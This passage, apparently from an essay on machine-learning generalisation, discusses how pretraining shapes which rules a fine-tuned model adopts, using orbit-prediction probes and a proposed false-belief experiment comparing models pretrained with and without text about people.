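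In the network given 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In the network given only two, R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Although both networks had trained on the same kind of orbits, the first had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second something like Newton's account of the force behind them. Liu and colleagues didn't test how their networks would generalise from a few new examples, but a network organised around ellipses would probably do so differently from one organised around forces.

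Some preferences exist before a network has learned anything. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks sometimes rely on an easier feature even when a harder one predicts the labels better, and that the internal states of an untrained network can help predict which features it will use. Perhaps a model that outputs "drawer" merely learned the simpler rule. This explanation is hard to assess because researchers define simplicity in several ways. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists some of these definitions, including whether a model with fewer parameters can learn a rule and whether a linear probe can decode a feature before training. Which of two rules is simpler may well depend on the definition.

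The best reply is to vary the pretraining data while keeping the architecture and the fine-tuning examples the same. If the preference then changes, neither the architecture nor a fixed bias toward simple rules can explain the change. Warstadt and colleagues came close to this design. Vafa and colleagues used a cruder version, comparing pretrained networks with untrained ones. Their Othello results counted against the idea that pretraining had instilled a preference for the board.

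Changing the amount of pretraining doesn't isolate the effect of knowing one subject. More text of any kind might make a model favour abstract rules over superficial ones, just as pretraining without relevant content can speed up learning. To find out whether text about people matters, a researcher needs a comparison model pretrained without that text in particular.

### How the scientific model extends the forty descriptions

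The developer could use her ambiguous descriptions to fine-tune the scientific model, the ordinary model and the restricted model, which has never read about people. If the scientific and ordinary models then predict that the man will look in the drawer, and the restricted model predicts the cupboard, the scientific model has probably learned about belief from text that the filter missed. If all three predict the drawer, their preference for it must come from something else.

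She would have to rule out other surface regularities. The drawer is also the first place the story mentions, so some of her test cases should mention the cupboard first. The model could also have learned a rule about stored information from reading about things other than people. A thermostat with a stuck sensor keeps heating a warm room, and a foraging animal returns to a spot where the food is gone. A model that has read about such things might predict that the man will act on outdated information without having any wider understanding of him.

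Harder cases would help with this, such as a woman who dislikes a present but thanks her brother warmly because he is watching her open it. To predict her thanks, a model has to take account of what she wants him to believe, and little in the literature on thermostats or foraging would suggest that. The training descriptions would have to leave open how people respond to presents they dislike, for instance by including only people who like theirs.

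If the scientific model follows the surface rule instead, the developer has learned less, because the model may represent beliefs without relying on them, as the RoBERTa models did with grammar. She could follow Warstadt and colleagues by adding a few descriptions in which somebody is wrong about where something is, and counting how many the model needs before it switches to the belief rule. If the scientific model switches after two and the restricted model after thirty, the scientific model was already much closer to predicting people by their beliefs, even though both learned the original forty descriptions equally fast.
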